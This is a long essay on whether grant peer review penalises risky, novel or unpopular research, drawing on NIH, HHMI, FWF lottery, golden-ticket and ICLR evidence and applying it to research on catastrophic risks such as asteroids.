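*Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) reports that an NIH panel has about twenty members, only a few of whom read any one application closely. These reviewers score its significance, innovation, approach, investigator and research environment, then give it an overall score that they need not calculate from those five. They may change their scores after the discussion, and the NIH then averages the scores of the whole panel. When institutes still relied on a funding line, they departed from the order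 of these averages only about 5% of the time.

Reviewers seem to care most about whether the work can be done. *Risk evaluation in peer review of grant applications* (Gallo, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) cites an analysis of NIH proposals in which the overall score correlated more strongly with the score for approach, which covers methods and feasibility, than with the scores for significance and innovation.

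Averaging can favour a proposal that no reviewer gives the top score over one that most reviewers do. Suppose an institute funds any proposal with an average of 3.1 or better on the NIH's scale, where 1 is best. If three reviewers each give a proposal a 3, it averages 3.0 and is funded. If two reviewers give another proposal a 1 and the third gives it an 8, it averages 3.33 and is not funded.

A whole panel can produce the same result. Suppose the three reviewers keep their scores after the discussion, eleven of the other seventeen members side with the enthusiasts and give the disputed proposal a 2, and six side with the critic and give it a 6. Thirteen of the twenty members scored it better than 3, but its average is 3.4, so it loses to a proposal that everybody scored 3. Rejected proposals with a supporter are fairly common. In part of one Swiss National Science Foundation competition,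 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who had voted above the funding boundary, according to Haining Wang's *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026).

On a scale like the NIH's, where 1 is the best score and 9 the worst, critics also have more influence than enthusiasts when the funding cutoff is strict. If a proposal's average is 3, a 1 is two points better than the average and a 9 is six points worse, so it takes three 1s to offset one 9.

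Disagreement among reviewers can also help an applicant. Suppose a proposal would average 4, well short of the funding line, if every qualified scientist scored it. Three randomly chosen reviewers will average 3.1 or better about 6% of the time if individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and about 22% of the time if the standard deviation is 2 points. Wider disagreement therefore helps proposals that would normally lose and hurts those that would normally win. Critics of averaging must also argue that disagreement is a sign of something valuable that the average discards.

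An application can also fail without being discussed by the panel. In 2007 the biochemist Katalin Karikó, whose work with Drew Weissman on messenger RNA was later used in two of the COVID-19 vaccines, applied to the NIH for a grant related to strokes. The panel never discussed her application because the reviewers placed it in the lower half. Two of them called the work novel, while a third complained of a "relative lack of novelty". The reviewers also asked for more preliminary data, and one said some experiments would very probably not work. In *Funding Risky Research*, Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers (2021), who got these reviews from Karikó, treat her long run of rejections as a possible case of panels avoiding risk. They acknowledge another explanation for the early rejections, which is that nobody then knew how to stop the immune system from attacking synthetic RNA, and she had few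 publications.

### What reviewers do with risk, novelty and other people's scores

Stephen Gallo and Karen Schmaling (2022) asked 605 experienced reviewers to evaluate mock review statements. According to Wang, statements describing higher risk received more varied scores. If real panels behave the same way, they will disagree about risky projects more often than about safe ones.

Gallo and colleagues had earlier surveyed reviewers and applicants in the life sciences. Of the reviewers, 58% said that the risks of innovative research affected the scores they gave, but only 27% of applicants remembered a comment about risk in their latest feedback. A rejected applicant may therefore never learn that risk was the reason. Only 9.4% of the 13,091 people invited replied, and reviewers were not asked to show how much risk had changed their scores.

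In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, Kevin Boudreau and three colleagues (2016) assigned grant proposals to evaluators and measured each proposal's novelty by the share of its keywords that nobody had used before. More novel proposals got lower scores, and Franzoni and colleagues report that the most novel ones accounted for this result. Boudreau and his colleagues argue that experts make systematic mistakes when judging work beyond what anyone knows, and so score it below its true merit. The experiment cannot fully establish this, because the researchers controlled who read each proposal but not how novel it was, and the most novel proposals may also have been weaker in other ways.

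The experiment also measured intellectual distance, meaning how far a proposal was from the reviewer's own research. According to Carson and colleagues' summary, evaluators were harsher on proposals in their own area than on others. This finding is more secure because applicants had no say in whether a specialist or an outsider read their work. Specialists may have been harsher because they noticed more flaws. In a NASA robotics competition, a different team found that experts judging proposals in their own field put feasibility first, even when this disadvantaged more innovative solutions.

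Jacqueline Lane and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments in which evaluators scored real submissions for research awards, then saw other reviewers' scores and could revise their own. Evaluators who saw lower scores lowered their own by more than those who saw higher scores raised theirs. Panel meetings also show reviewers one another's opinions. In a separate study of many panels, discussion moved about one application in ten across a notional funding line, more often down than up. Jerrim and de Vries (2020) found that a single negative review cut a proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to about 25%, even when the other reviews were good.

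Carson and colleagues asked whether scientists would choose to average reviewers' scores if the decision were theirs. They invited 6,678 holders of NIH grants, and 563 completed one of two experiments. In the larger one, 313 scientists ranked sets of four proposals with titles and abstracts from real NIH grants. Each proposal came with thirty invented reviewer scores, along with their average and spread. The researchers varied the scores at random, so the quality of the science could not explain any preference for proposals that reviewers disagreed on.

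The scientists cared most about a proposal's average score. An improvement of one standard deviation in the average raised the chance that they would choose the proposal by 18 percentage points. The same relative increase in variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread, raised that chance by 1.8 points. They therefore preferred some disagreement, but would accept an average only 0.1 points worse in exchange for one more unit of variance.

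At that rate, the disputed proposal with scores of 1, 1 and 8 would beat the steady one. Its average is 0.33 points worse, but an extra variance of 3.3 would offset that, and its variance is nearly 11. The scientists might have been less generous to it, because they preferred disagreement that came from a few unusually good scores, and here it comes from one very bad score.

Scientists whose research was close to a proposal's topic were more tolerant of disagreement about the proposal, while those furthest away gave the disagreement almost no weight. This is compatible with Boudreau's finding that specialists are harsher, since a specialist may score a proposal low and still know that colleagues' disagreement about it is no reason to reject it.

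In the smaller experiment, 250 scientists each chose four proposals out of ten. When Carson and colleagues cut the budget to three, the scientists tended to drop the proposal with more disputed scores. When the budget grew to five, they did not favor disputed proposals when adding a fifth. A tight budget may therefore make panels more cautious, but a larger one would not necessarily lead them to take more risks.

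Carson and colleagues also found that one very bad score lowered a proposal's chances about as much as one very good score raised them. This appears to contradict Lane's result, probably because Lane's evaluators were reconsidering an opinion they had already formed, while Carson's saw a finished set of scores for a proposal they had never judged. If so, negative opinions gain their extra influence during the discussion, before anyone averages the scores, and a funder that changed only the formula would not remove it.

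Carson and colleagues used the preferences they had measured to re-rank four sets of scores, some from earlier experiments with real submissions. This changed a modest share of the funded proposals, about 5%, or about 10% with the preferences of scientists close to the topic. The preferences came from hypothetical choices, and the scientists had no institute director to answer to if a disputed project failed.

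### Sixty-three thousand NIH grants

The largest study of real decisions covers renewals of the R01, the NIH's standard grant for scientists who run their own laboratories. When an R01 ends, its holder can compete for a renewal. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examines whether scientists who had taken more risks were less likely to get one, using 103,164 grant cycles from about 63,000 grants between 1980 and 2015. Of these cycles, 45.2% led to a renewal.

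The NIH does not usually let researchers see rejected applications, so Azoulay and Greenblatt inferred how risky a project was from the papers it had already produced. They used four measures of risk, and the table compares the riskiest tenth of grant cycles with the safest tenth on each.

| Measure | A grant cycle counts as riskier when | Gap in renewal rate | Gap after allowing for publications |
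|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | its most cited and least cited papers lie far apart | 9.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Disruption | later papers cite its work but ignore the earlier work it drew on | 11.1 points | 4.6 points |
| Pivoting | its papers combine topics the scientist had not combined in the previous five years | 6.9 points | 9.2 points |
| Standing out | its papers combine topics that no other scientist funded through the same panel that year had combined in a proposal | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |

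The riskier grants did worse on every measure. Relative to average renewal rates, the gaps in the third column range from about 10% for standing out to 24% for disruption. These gaps are adjusted for the scientist's age, sex, degree, earlier citations and earlier NIH funding, the institution's NIH funding, and the grant's panel, year and length.

The last column, derived from the coefficients in Azoulay and Greenblatt's fullest model, also adjusts for how many papers the scientist published during the grant and how prestigious the journals were. It is hard to say which column is right. Able scientists publish more and may also take different risks, so leaving publications out could distort the comparison. But a risky project may fail to get renewed because it produced fewer papers, and adjusting for publications then removes part of the penalty the study is meant to measure. Azoulay and Greenblatt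 therefore report both versions.

Allowing for publications matters most for the disruption result. With that adjustment, the most disruptive tenth did slightly better than the middle of the range, and the remaining gap exists because the least disruptive tenth did especially well. The penalty for pivoting, however, grew. Azoulay and Greenblatt also considered whether panels were only penalizing scientists who had departed from an approved plan, but they found a similar penalty among scientists whose original application had proposed the change of direction.

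The penalty was larger on most of the measures for new investigators (scientists in their first R01) and for scientists within ten years of finishing their training. It was smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, although there were too few of them for precise estimates.

More novel grants were more likely to be renewed, by about as much as riskier grants were less likely. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured a grant's novelty as the share of topic combinations in its papers that had first appeared in the biomedical literature within the previous three years. Controlling for novelty did not reduce the penalty for risk much. NIH panels evidently favor new work as long as it also looks likely to succeed.

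Azoulay and Greenblatt think the penalty may be larger than it should be. A funder learns more from trying something when it knows little about the likely value of the result, so it should tolerate risk most in new areas and with unknown scientists. The study found that panels were less tolerant of risk from new scientists and, for two kinds of risk (pivoting and standing out), in more novel areas. This may not be a mistake, because when an unknown scientist fails, a panel has no record to show whether the problem was hard or the scientist cannot run a laboratory.

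They also compared the later results of renewed grants. If panels hold risky projects to a higher standard, the ones that win renewal should turn out better. Patents cited papers from riskier renewed grants more often on all four measures, although for extreme outcomes the relationship reversed after allowing for earlier productivity. These averages don't establish that panels applied a higher standard, because risky projects that succeed may have more valuable results even if panels apply one standard to everybody. Detecting a higher standard would require comparing the projects that only just won renewal.

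Azoulay and Greenblatt call their estimates a lower bound. Every scientist in the data had already won an R01, so panels had presumably already rejected many of the riskiest proposals. The data also exclude projects that published nothing and ideas that scientists never submitted because they expected a rejection.

They also say that the estimates are not causal. The estimates are therefore a lower bound on the true penalty only if the gap is a response to risk. Some of the gap could reflect factors missing from the data, such as poor management, which might both produce uneven papers and lead to a scientist losing the renewal. A statistical check suggested that hidden factors would have to matter more than all the recorded ones to explain the gaps away, but the check relies on assumptions about how hidden factors behave. Some scientists may also have moved on without applying for renewal,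 but most probably did apply, because the NIH funded 34.5% of renewal applications in 2015, close to the 35.9% of grants renewed in the sample that year. Azoulay (2023) added in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, an earlier summary of the project, that nobody had yet checked the four measures against expert judgments of risk.

### Novelty in promises and in results

The reward for novelty at the NIH seems to conflict with Boudreau's experiment and with evidence from the European Research Council (ERC), which the European Union set up in 2007 to fund research with a high chance of failure and a high possible gain. Reinhilde Veugelers, Paula Stephan and Jian Wang studied the ERC's Starting Grants, which go to early-career scientists. They measured novelty by new journal combinations, as they had in earlier work on published papers. Franzoni and colleagues, two of whom worked on the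 study, report that applicants with a history of highly novel papers were significantly less likely to win a grant.

Most of the ERC penalty arose in the first stage of selection, when panel members judge many applications from a short summary and a CV. Highly novel papers tend to appear in less prestigious journals and receive fewer early citations, so a reviewer who skims a CV for journal prestige or citations would mark down novel applicants even without having any opinion about novelty. Young applicants who were rejected at the second stage later produced fewer novel papers than the winners did.

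These results may be consistent if panels reward novelty that has already worked. A scientist seeking renewal can show a panel what the new combination of topics produced. The applicants in Boudreau's experiment could only promise results, and ERC applicants had results too recent for other scientists to have noticed. This would match Gross and Bergstrom's argument that grant applicants have to persuade doubters before doing the work. But the three studies also defined novelty differently, which may explain part of the contrast.

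Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya, however, found that the NIH had become less inclined over several decades to fund work that builds on the most recent advances. Both findings could be true, because a scientist can be at a disadvantage when first competing for a grant and make up some of it at renewal.

Outside biomedicine, panels appear to mark down proposals that span several disciplines. Lindell Bromham and two colleagues (2016) studied more than 18,000 proposals to the Australian Research Council and found that the chance of funding fell as a proposal drew on more distant fields. In Britain, a study of applications to the main public funder of engineering and physical sciences found that teams whose members had published across several fields were less likely to win funding, but those who did win were more successful afterwards than other winners. This would be expected if panels judged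 such teams too strictly, although the finding is based on a comparison of averages.

### The case for caution

Panels can have good reasons to prefer safe projects, and Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some penalty for risk may be justified. Officials who hand out public money answer to politicians, who may prefer steady successes to many failures and an occasional triumph. Politicians' attacks on NIH grants in the early 2000s show that this pressure is real.

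A large funder can nevertheless absorb failures that would ruin an individual. In the earlier example, a risky project succeeds 20% of the time and is worth 6, while a safe one succeeds 90% of the time and is worth 1. A funder that pays for a hundred safe projects gets about 90 units of value. A hundred risky projects would match that with fifteen successes, and they will produce at least that many about 92% of the time. This works only if the projects fail independently and somebody looks at the whole collection, whereas panels usually judge proposals one at a time, as Franzoni and colleagues point out. The funder would also have to explain an average of eighty failures.

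Applicants also tend to be overconfident. If they sincerely put a project's chance of success at 20% but the true figure is 14%, the risky project in the example is worth 0.84 on average, and a panel is right to prefer the safe one, worth 0.9. A panel that discounts ambitious claims may therefore be correcting an error, but a uniform discount also penalises applicants who estimate their chances accurately.

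Tolerating novelty may not always lead to better results. In *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) linked 8,715 NSF awards for education research to the recipients' later papers. A proposal's novelty had only limited and uneven associations with how much the recipients published and how often others cited them. The data cover only funded proposals, and education research may have effects that citations don't measure.

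People on both sides also cite the unreliability of scores. Nicholas Graves and colleagues (2011) simulated drawing different reviewers for 2,705 Australian applications. Of the 620 that had won funding, 59% would sometimes have lost, and only 9% of all the applications would have won every time. An earlier study of another competition estimated that the choice of two reviewers alone could give even the best-ranked proposal a 9–35% chance of losing. Meetings do not reliably make scores more consistent. When two randomly chosen panels scored the same 65 proposals, their scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores.

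Scores also predict results poorly. Among 6,873 grants from the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, the panel's ranking was barely better than chance at identifying the grants that would produce a paper in the top tenth for citations. Such studies include only funded grants, whose scores were all fairly good, so they cannot show whether panels correctly rejected the worst applications. After Congress briefly gave the same institute extra money in 2009, it funded 165 grants that had missed the funding cutoff. Their citation impact per dollar did not differ detectably from that of 458 grants that had met it, which suggests that scores near the cutoff are not very informative.

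Averaging more reviewers' scores reduces this noise. Suppose each score is the proposal's true merit plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The average of three independent scores then has an error of about 0.9 points, and the average of twenty has an error of about 0.3. A single enthusiastic score might reflect insight, but it might equally be a random error. Among 10,625 papers rejected by a machine-learning conference, Wang found that those with the best average scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. This is evidence against rules that follow a lone supporter, including golden tickets, but it concerns finished papers in one field. Grant reviewers must also guess whether the research will succeed, and a lone supporter may know something about that.

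Noise in reviewers' scores cannot justify a systematic penalty on risky proposals. If reviewers cannot tell which proposals near the funding line are better, they have little basis for preferring the safer ones. Random error would spread rejections evenly across risky and safe projects, but Azoulay and Greenblatt found that rejections were uneven.

### Proposals to study catastrophes

None of these studies reports separate results, such as success rates or average scores, for proposals to study catastrophes. Franzoni and colleagues use "risk" to mean uncertainty about what a project will yield, not the possibility of harm. So any conclusion about catastrophe research has to come from asking which of the mechanisms would affect a proposal like the one about plastic-eating microbes.

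The effect of averaging would also apply to speculative risk research, since it depends only on the scores. Penalties for interdisciplinary work probably would too, and the evidence for them from Australia and Britain comes from outside biomedicine. A panel organised around one discipline would have few members able to judge all of the microbe proposal.

The penalty for risky projects applies less clearly to speculative risk research. Measuring how fast microbes digest plastic is routine work that will almost certainly produce a result, so a panel that dislikes failure has no reason to object to it. The same panel might object to the part of the proposal that estimates the damage from a worldwide power failure, because the applicants cannot offer preliminary data on an event that has never happened. Applicants could improve their chances by proposing only the measurements, but they would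 then have no funding to work out whether the microbes are dangerous.

Changing direction is probably a larger obstacle. The penalty for pivoting was the one that grew after adjusting for publications, and many scientists who start studying a catastrophic risk have to leave the subject in which they made their name. The NIH data cover only scientists who were trying to keep a grant they already held. A scientist seeking a first grant in an unfamiliar field could do worse, or could do better if the panel judges the proposal on its own merits.

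Carson's finding that scientists like some disagreement is only slightly reassuring, because giving extra credit for disputed scores helps a proposal only if somebody on the panel supports it. If a subject has fallen into a reputation trap, every reviewer may give the proposal a 7 out of contempt, leaving no disagreement to reward. None of the experiments measured contempt. Reviewers could give the microbe proposal the same low score because they thought the methods weak or the danger negligible, or because they did not want colleagues to see them supporting it.

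It would also be hard to show that panels were too cautious. Azoulay and Greenblatt could look for patents that cited the riskier grants, but a study that helps prevent a disaster may leave no patent and no visible success. The argument that a funder can spread its risks is also weaker here. In the earlier example of a hundred warnings, each with a 0.2% chance of being correct, there is an 82% chance that none of them is. A funder that paid to study all hundred would most likely have no correct warning to show the politicians who supply its budget, even if every decision had been sensible. Accountability for public money therefore discourages this kind of research more than it discourages risky drug trials, some of which will visibly succeed.

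To separate some of these explanations, a funder could send reviewers two versions of the microbe proposal with identical methods and budgets, one presented as research on recycling and the other as research on a threat to the power supply, and compare the scores. The NIH's existing records would be less useful because the agency destroys individual reviewers' scores to protect their confidentiality. Even its own staff cannot find out whether one hostile reviewer or an indifferent panel led to the rejection of a proposal about a risk.

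## What happened when funders changed the selection rule

If review panels regularly reject valuable unconventional work, funders that select differently should find some of it. Several funders have tried other selection rules, and their results are the closest thing to a test of the claim. Most of these schemes are small, and none was set up for research on catastrophes.

### Paying for people

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, supports biomedical scientists for years at a time and lets them choose their projects. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2011, examined whether these scientists work differently from comparable scientists on NIH grants.

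Mario Capecchi applied to the NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two but unanimously disliked the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought the new DNA would almost never find its matching sequence. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop that project. He used the grant to pursue it anyway and put nearly all his effort into it, knowing that he would lose his funding if he had no strong data in time. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize in 2007.

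The comparison tests a theory by Gustavo Manso about how to persuade people to try untested methods. Under the best contract in his model, the worker isn't punished for early failure, is rewarded for long-run success and gets feedback along the way. The later reward is meant to stop the worker from idling in the meantime.

HHMI roughly follows this approach. Its appointments typically last five years, with at least one renewal, and scientists who lose their appointment get two more years of funding to wind down. At renewal, scientists submit only their five most notable papers. Among the scientists studied, 15.5% lost their appointment at the first review and 28.3% of the rest at the second. Those with more publications, or a larger number of highly cited papers, were more likely to survive the second review, but neither made a detectable difference at the first.

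Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still needed NIH grants. The HHMI group was already ahead, averaging 8.5 papers among the most cited 1%, against 3.7 for the prize winners. The researchers therefore gave more weight to prize winners whose records resembled those of HHMI appointees, dropped people with no counterpart in the other group, and compared how much each scientist's output changed.

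By the study's preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most cited 1%. HHMI scientists also published about a third more flops, meaning papers cited less than any they had written before. They took up newer topics and moved further from their old ones. Their output began to diverge from the comparison group's only four or five years after appointment, by which time a typical NIH grant would have come up for renewal.

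The extra failures are the best evidence that the scientists took more risks, since picking rising stars would not be expected to produce more failures. But the jury may have been good at spotting people who were about to branch out anyway. HHMI scientists also had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH grantees. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the scheme might not work on a larger scale, because it depends on exceptional scientists and on detailed advice from eminent reviewers, who have limited time.

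When HHMI scientists applied for NIH grants, reviewers gave them worse scores than the prize winners received. The researchers take this as a sign that NIH review discourages exploration, though they concede that scientists with HHMI money may write less careful applications.

HHMI still relied on the judgment of peers. A university had to nominate each candidate, and a jury then looked for a major independent success and treated NIH grants as a sign of good management. Someone known mainly for work on a danger that peers considered disreputable would have had little chance of being selected. The scheme would help a respected microbiologist who already had an HHMI appointment and then began to worry about plastic-eating microbes. That scientist could start studying them the next day without asking anyone, but would eventually need five notable papers, and a warning that nobody can confirm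 might not count as one.

### Drawing lots

Under a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and a random draw decides which of those get money. Supporters assume that reviewers can recognise flawed proposals but cannot reliably rank the good ones. *Reforming research funding* (Bornmann and Schweiger, 2025) bases this premise on a review of the evidence. The philosopher Shahar Avin argued in 2019 that a random draw protects unconventional work. Unlike a ranking, a draw does not reflect the tastes that reviewers share.

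A lottery protects unconventional proposals only once they pass the reviewers' threshold, and those on a subject caught in a reputation trap may never pass it. Suppose 30 of 100 proposals pass, five of the 30 are unconventional, and the funder can afford ten grants. If a panel ranks the five last among the 30, none of them gets a grant. In a draw, each has a one-in-three chance, so on average they win 1.7 grants. But if the reviewers let only one of the five over the threshold, the average falls to about 0.4.

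The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) has run a scheme of this kind since 2019. Its 1000 Ideas programme gives up to about €175,000 over two years to early-stage ideas that would probably fail to win funding elsewhere. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes the selection process. Two members of the FWF's board score each anonymous proposal from 1 to 5 for its transformative potential and its approach. Proposals that average about 4 or more go to two members of an international jury. Jury members may also choose to review lower-scoring proposals. The jury recommends some proposals for immediate funding and puts others in a pool, from which the board draws a similar number of winners at random. Winners never learn whether the jury or the draw selected them.

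In one recent call of about 220 applications, 50 to 60 got the full jury review. About ten more had divided the two board members, and the remaining 150 or so had low or nearly low scores from both. Two established scientists therefore still decided the outcome for most applicants. Hiding applicants' names protects people who lack prestige, but reviewers can still see and reject a subject they find ridiculous.

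The programme funded 107 of its first 1,135 applications. Its results fit the idea that it supports bolder work. Publications by funded applicants became more novel, measured by unusual combinations of fields, than those of unfunded applicants, and their citation counts varied more widely than those from the FWF's ordinary grants. About a fifth of award-holders said that their original approach had failed, although Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, puts the share at about a quarter. Most still reported no trouble publishing. These answers come from the 62% of award-holders who replied, and the rest may have done worse.

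The evaluators also report that the projects led to €47.5 million in later grants, compared with the €16.3 million the FWF spent. This probably overstates what the programme achieved, because about four-fifths of the award-holders who gave their career stage were established or leading researchers, who would have won some of that money anyway.

Vingre and her colleagues have weaker evidence on the draw itself. They found that under the lottery an applicant's past citations mattered less for success and the novelty of earlier work mattered more. A fair draw gives no weight to citations, so the first finding is unsurprising. But it gives no weight to novelty either, so the second must be due to chance or to which proposals reached the pool. Only about 20 grants were awarded each year, perhaps half of them by lottery, so chance could explain much of it. The evaluators themselves treat the lottery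 results as only indicative.

The survey weakly suggests that the screening still removes some unorthodox work. Among unfunded applicants, 38% strongly agreed that their project challenged core assumptions in their field, compared with 31% of award-holders. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, and rejected applicants may be inclined to see their own work as unorthodox.

To limit the danger to careers, the FWF does not let 1000 Ideas grants pay for doctoral students, and it requires project leaders to already hold at least a half-time post funded from elsewhere. In its reply to the evaluation, the FWF said that, budget permitting, it would keep 1000 Ideas as a separate programme with the option of a draw.

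The microbe proposal would not fit the programme well. Applicants must propose basic research that could transform a field, and the proposal would apply ordinary microbiology and engineering to a question few people ask.

The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began drawing lots for its small grants in 2022, partly to reduce its assessors' workload and partly because a draw is less open to unconscious bias. The British Academy's *'Promising' results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reported a more ethnically and institutionally diverse set of winners. After four rounds, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning. The rise in applications suggests that a selection rule can affect who applies, which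 matters if scientists avoid proposing odd ideas because they expect rejection. It also means that the rise among winners does not prove that the old panels had been turning good minority applicants away. Neither account covers whether the ideas became more unusual. The British Academy extended the method to another programme in autumn 2024 and is working with two independent academics on a fuller analysis.

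Scientists seem willing to accept a lottery if reviewers have screened the proposals first. New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a lottery for one of its schemes, and Wang cites a survey in which the council's applicants favoured random selection by about two to one. In another survey he cites, scientists rejected lotteries that had no screening.

### Leaving it to one official

ARPA-E, the American energy agency that has funded cold fusion projects, uses outside reviewers but lets a programme director decide. The argument for this is that one well-informed person can find useful information in reviewers' scores and comments that an average hides.

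According to Wang's summary of a 2024 study by Goldstein and Kearney, the directors tend to use this freedom to choose proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative. The projects they chose showed no significant loss in short-term performance. This mildly supports the critics of panels, since it suggests that a funder can back disputed work without getting weaker results. But if averaging buried especially good proposals, the directors should have done better than a panel, and the study did not compare them with a panel that had the same budget. Short-term performance is also a poor guide to a project whose value might take ten years to appear.

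An agency run this way can fund a disreputable subject, as happened with cold fusion, though Google had already made cold fusion easier to defend. But one official can also exclude a subject entirely, and an applicant whom that official finds ridiculous has no other reviewer to appeal to.

### Golden tickets

Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, set up its Villum Experiment programme for ideas that may seem "unripe, too risky and even naive at first glance", which it thinks consensus panels may exclude. Since 2017 each reviewer has had a golden ticket that guarantees funding for one application regardless of the other reviewers' scores, as Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review on the nature* describes. The reviewers do not know who the applicants are, and *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider,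 2025) reports that they do not deliberate. Skipping deliberation removes the stage at which one reviewer's bad opinion seems to pull down the others' scores.

Of all these rules, a golden ticket should help most with a subject that nearly everyone despises. Suppose one qualified scientist in 20 thinks the danger from plastic-eating microbes deserves study, and the rest would give the proposal a very low score. Its average score would be too low to enter a lottery. But if ten reviewers read it, there is a 40% chance that at least one is sympathetic. That reviewer would still have to prefer it to every other proposal in the pile, because each reviewer has only one ticket. A reviewer who works alone can back an embarrassing subject without having to defend it to colleagues at a meeting.

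Nobody has yet published evidence that the tickets select better research. Researchers at Aarhus University asked 24 grant-holders in interviews whether the scheme encouraged them to take risks, and a 2026 study by Bloch and colleagues used interviews and surveys to examine how grant-holders saw risk. Such studies can show that grant-holders felt free to take risks, but not that ordinary panels would have rejected their projects or that the projects were more valuable than those the tickets displaced.

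The NSF may produce more evidence. Its technology directorate described a golden ticket in 2023, and the agency proposed trials in its budget request for fiscal 2027. In September 2026 it announced an Office of Metascience, named for the study of how science works.

### Ten thousand rejected papers

Wang's September 2026 comparison of rejected machine-learning papers tested part of the idea without needing a funder to change its selection rule. The papers were submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes reviewers' scores even for work it rejects, so the study, unlike most studies of grant scores, is not limited to winners.

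Wang compared several rules for choosing which rejected papers a conference should accept if it had a few extra places, using 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. At a 10% budget, the number of extra places equals a tenth of the papers accepted that year. He judged each rule by its chosen papers' citations over two years, expressed as a percentile among all submissions from the same year.

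One of Wang's rules imitated a golden ticket by favoring papers with a single enthusiastic reviewer. It ranked papers by the gap between their two highest scores, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. For example, a paper with scores of 8, 3 and 3 has the same average as one with 5, 5 and 4, but only the first has a reviewer who scored it much higher than the others did. The table compares each rule with a lottery among all the rejected papers at the 10% budget.

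| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Gain over a lottery, in citation percentile points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best average score | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Widest disagreement | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Single enthusiast | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

The 7.75-point gap between the best-average and single-enthusiast rules has an interval from 4.35 to 11.09. Papers with a high score from one reviewer did better, but mainly because they also tended to have better averages. The advantage disappeared after Wang controlled for the average. He also matched 698 pairs of papers with the same average, year and number of reviewers, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it above the usual level for acceptance. The papers with such a supporter did better by 0.17 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

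Wang counted two rules as equivalent if they differed by less than five percentile points. By that standard, the single-enthusiast rule matched a lottery at the 10% budget. At the 5% budget, the data were too imprecise to establish equivalence. He chose the five-point margin after seeing preliminary results, which makes the finding somewhat less secure. He could also find later citations for only 69.8% of the rejected papers.

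The result counts against the simplest argument for golden tickets, that a single high score reveals quality the average hides. It counts much less against partial lotteries, because Wang's lottery drew from every rejected paper, while funders draw only from proposals that reviewers have approved. It also shows that reviewers' scores carried some information even among rejected work, though it covers only finished papers, not proposals.

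Real tickets might also do better than Wang's imitation. In *Wildcard in the review panel*, a guide from the European University Institute Library, reviewers are expected to use their tickets on proposals that they think are promising and suspect others will undervalue. That choice depends on what a reviewer knows about colleagues' prejudices, which a score does not record. Wang's reviewers had no tickets and no reason to be sparing with high scores. Villum Fonden could check whether real tickets do better by tracking the proposals that won through a ticket and comparing them with those another rule would have chosen.

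### What citations leave out

Supporters of golden tickets hope for rare, very large successes, which barely affect an average of percentiles. Suppose one rule picks ten papers that all reach the 60th percentile, and another picks nine at the 50th and one at the 100th. The second rule's average is five points lower, even if its best paper gets more citations than the other 19 combined. Wang himself says that his result does not cover such extremes. The HHMI study counted papers in the top 1% and found its largest effect there.

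A more serious difficulty for speculative risk research is that the reviewers and the people who later cite the papers come from the same community. If machine-learning researchers share a prejudice against a subject, they will give papers on it low scores and then not cite them, and the average score will seem to have predicted the papers' worth correctly. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its simulation of conference reviewing, which counts any taste that all readers share as quality, whether or not it is right. Wang's study can therefore show that a lone enthusiast is usually wrong about what colleagues will come to value, but not whether the enthusiast was wrong about a danger that the colleagues refuse to consider.

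Citations would be a doubtful measure of this research even if nobody were prejudiced. A funder that pays for a study of plastic-eating microbes wants to know whether to worry about them. If a careful study showed that the microbes die within hours outside an industrial tank, that could save a lot of money and anxiety, but few scientists would have reason to cite it.

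## Research on asteroid impacts, extreme warming and mirror bacteria

The histories of particular dangers are better evidence than citations, which cannot show whether scientists neglected a real danger. Astronomers who warned about asteroids put up with jokes for years before NASA funded a serious search. Climate scientists still argue over whether their field plays down the worst that warming could do. By contrast, biologists who warned in 2024 against building mirror bacteria, organisms made of mirror-image molecules, got a respectful hearing almost at once.

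### Asteroids and the "giggle factor"

An asteroid or comet more than a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 100,000 years, so the chance is roughly one in a thousand per century. The figure comes from *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) by Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist who took part in much of what he describes.

The Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson wrote about the danger of asteroid impacts in 1941, and Ralph Baldwin and Ernst Öpik did so over the next two decades. Öpik, and later the Nobel laureate Harold Urey, also suggested that impacts had caused mass extinctions. Chapman reports no attacks on any of them, but other scientists did nothing with their ideas.

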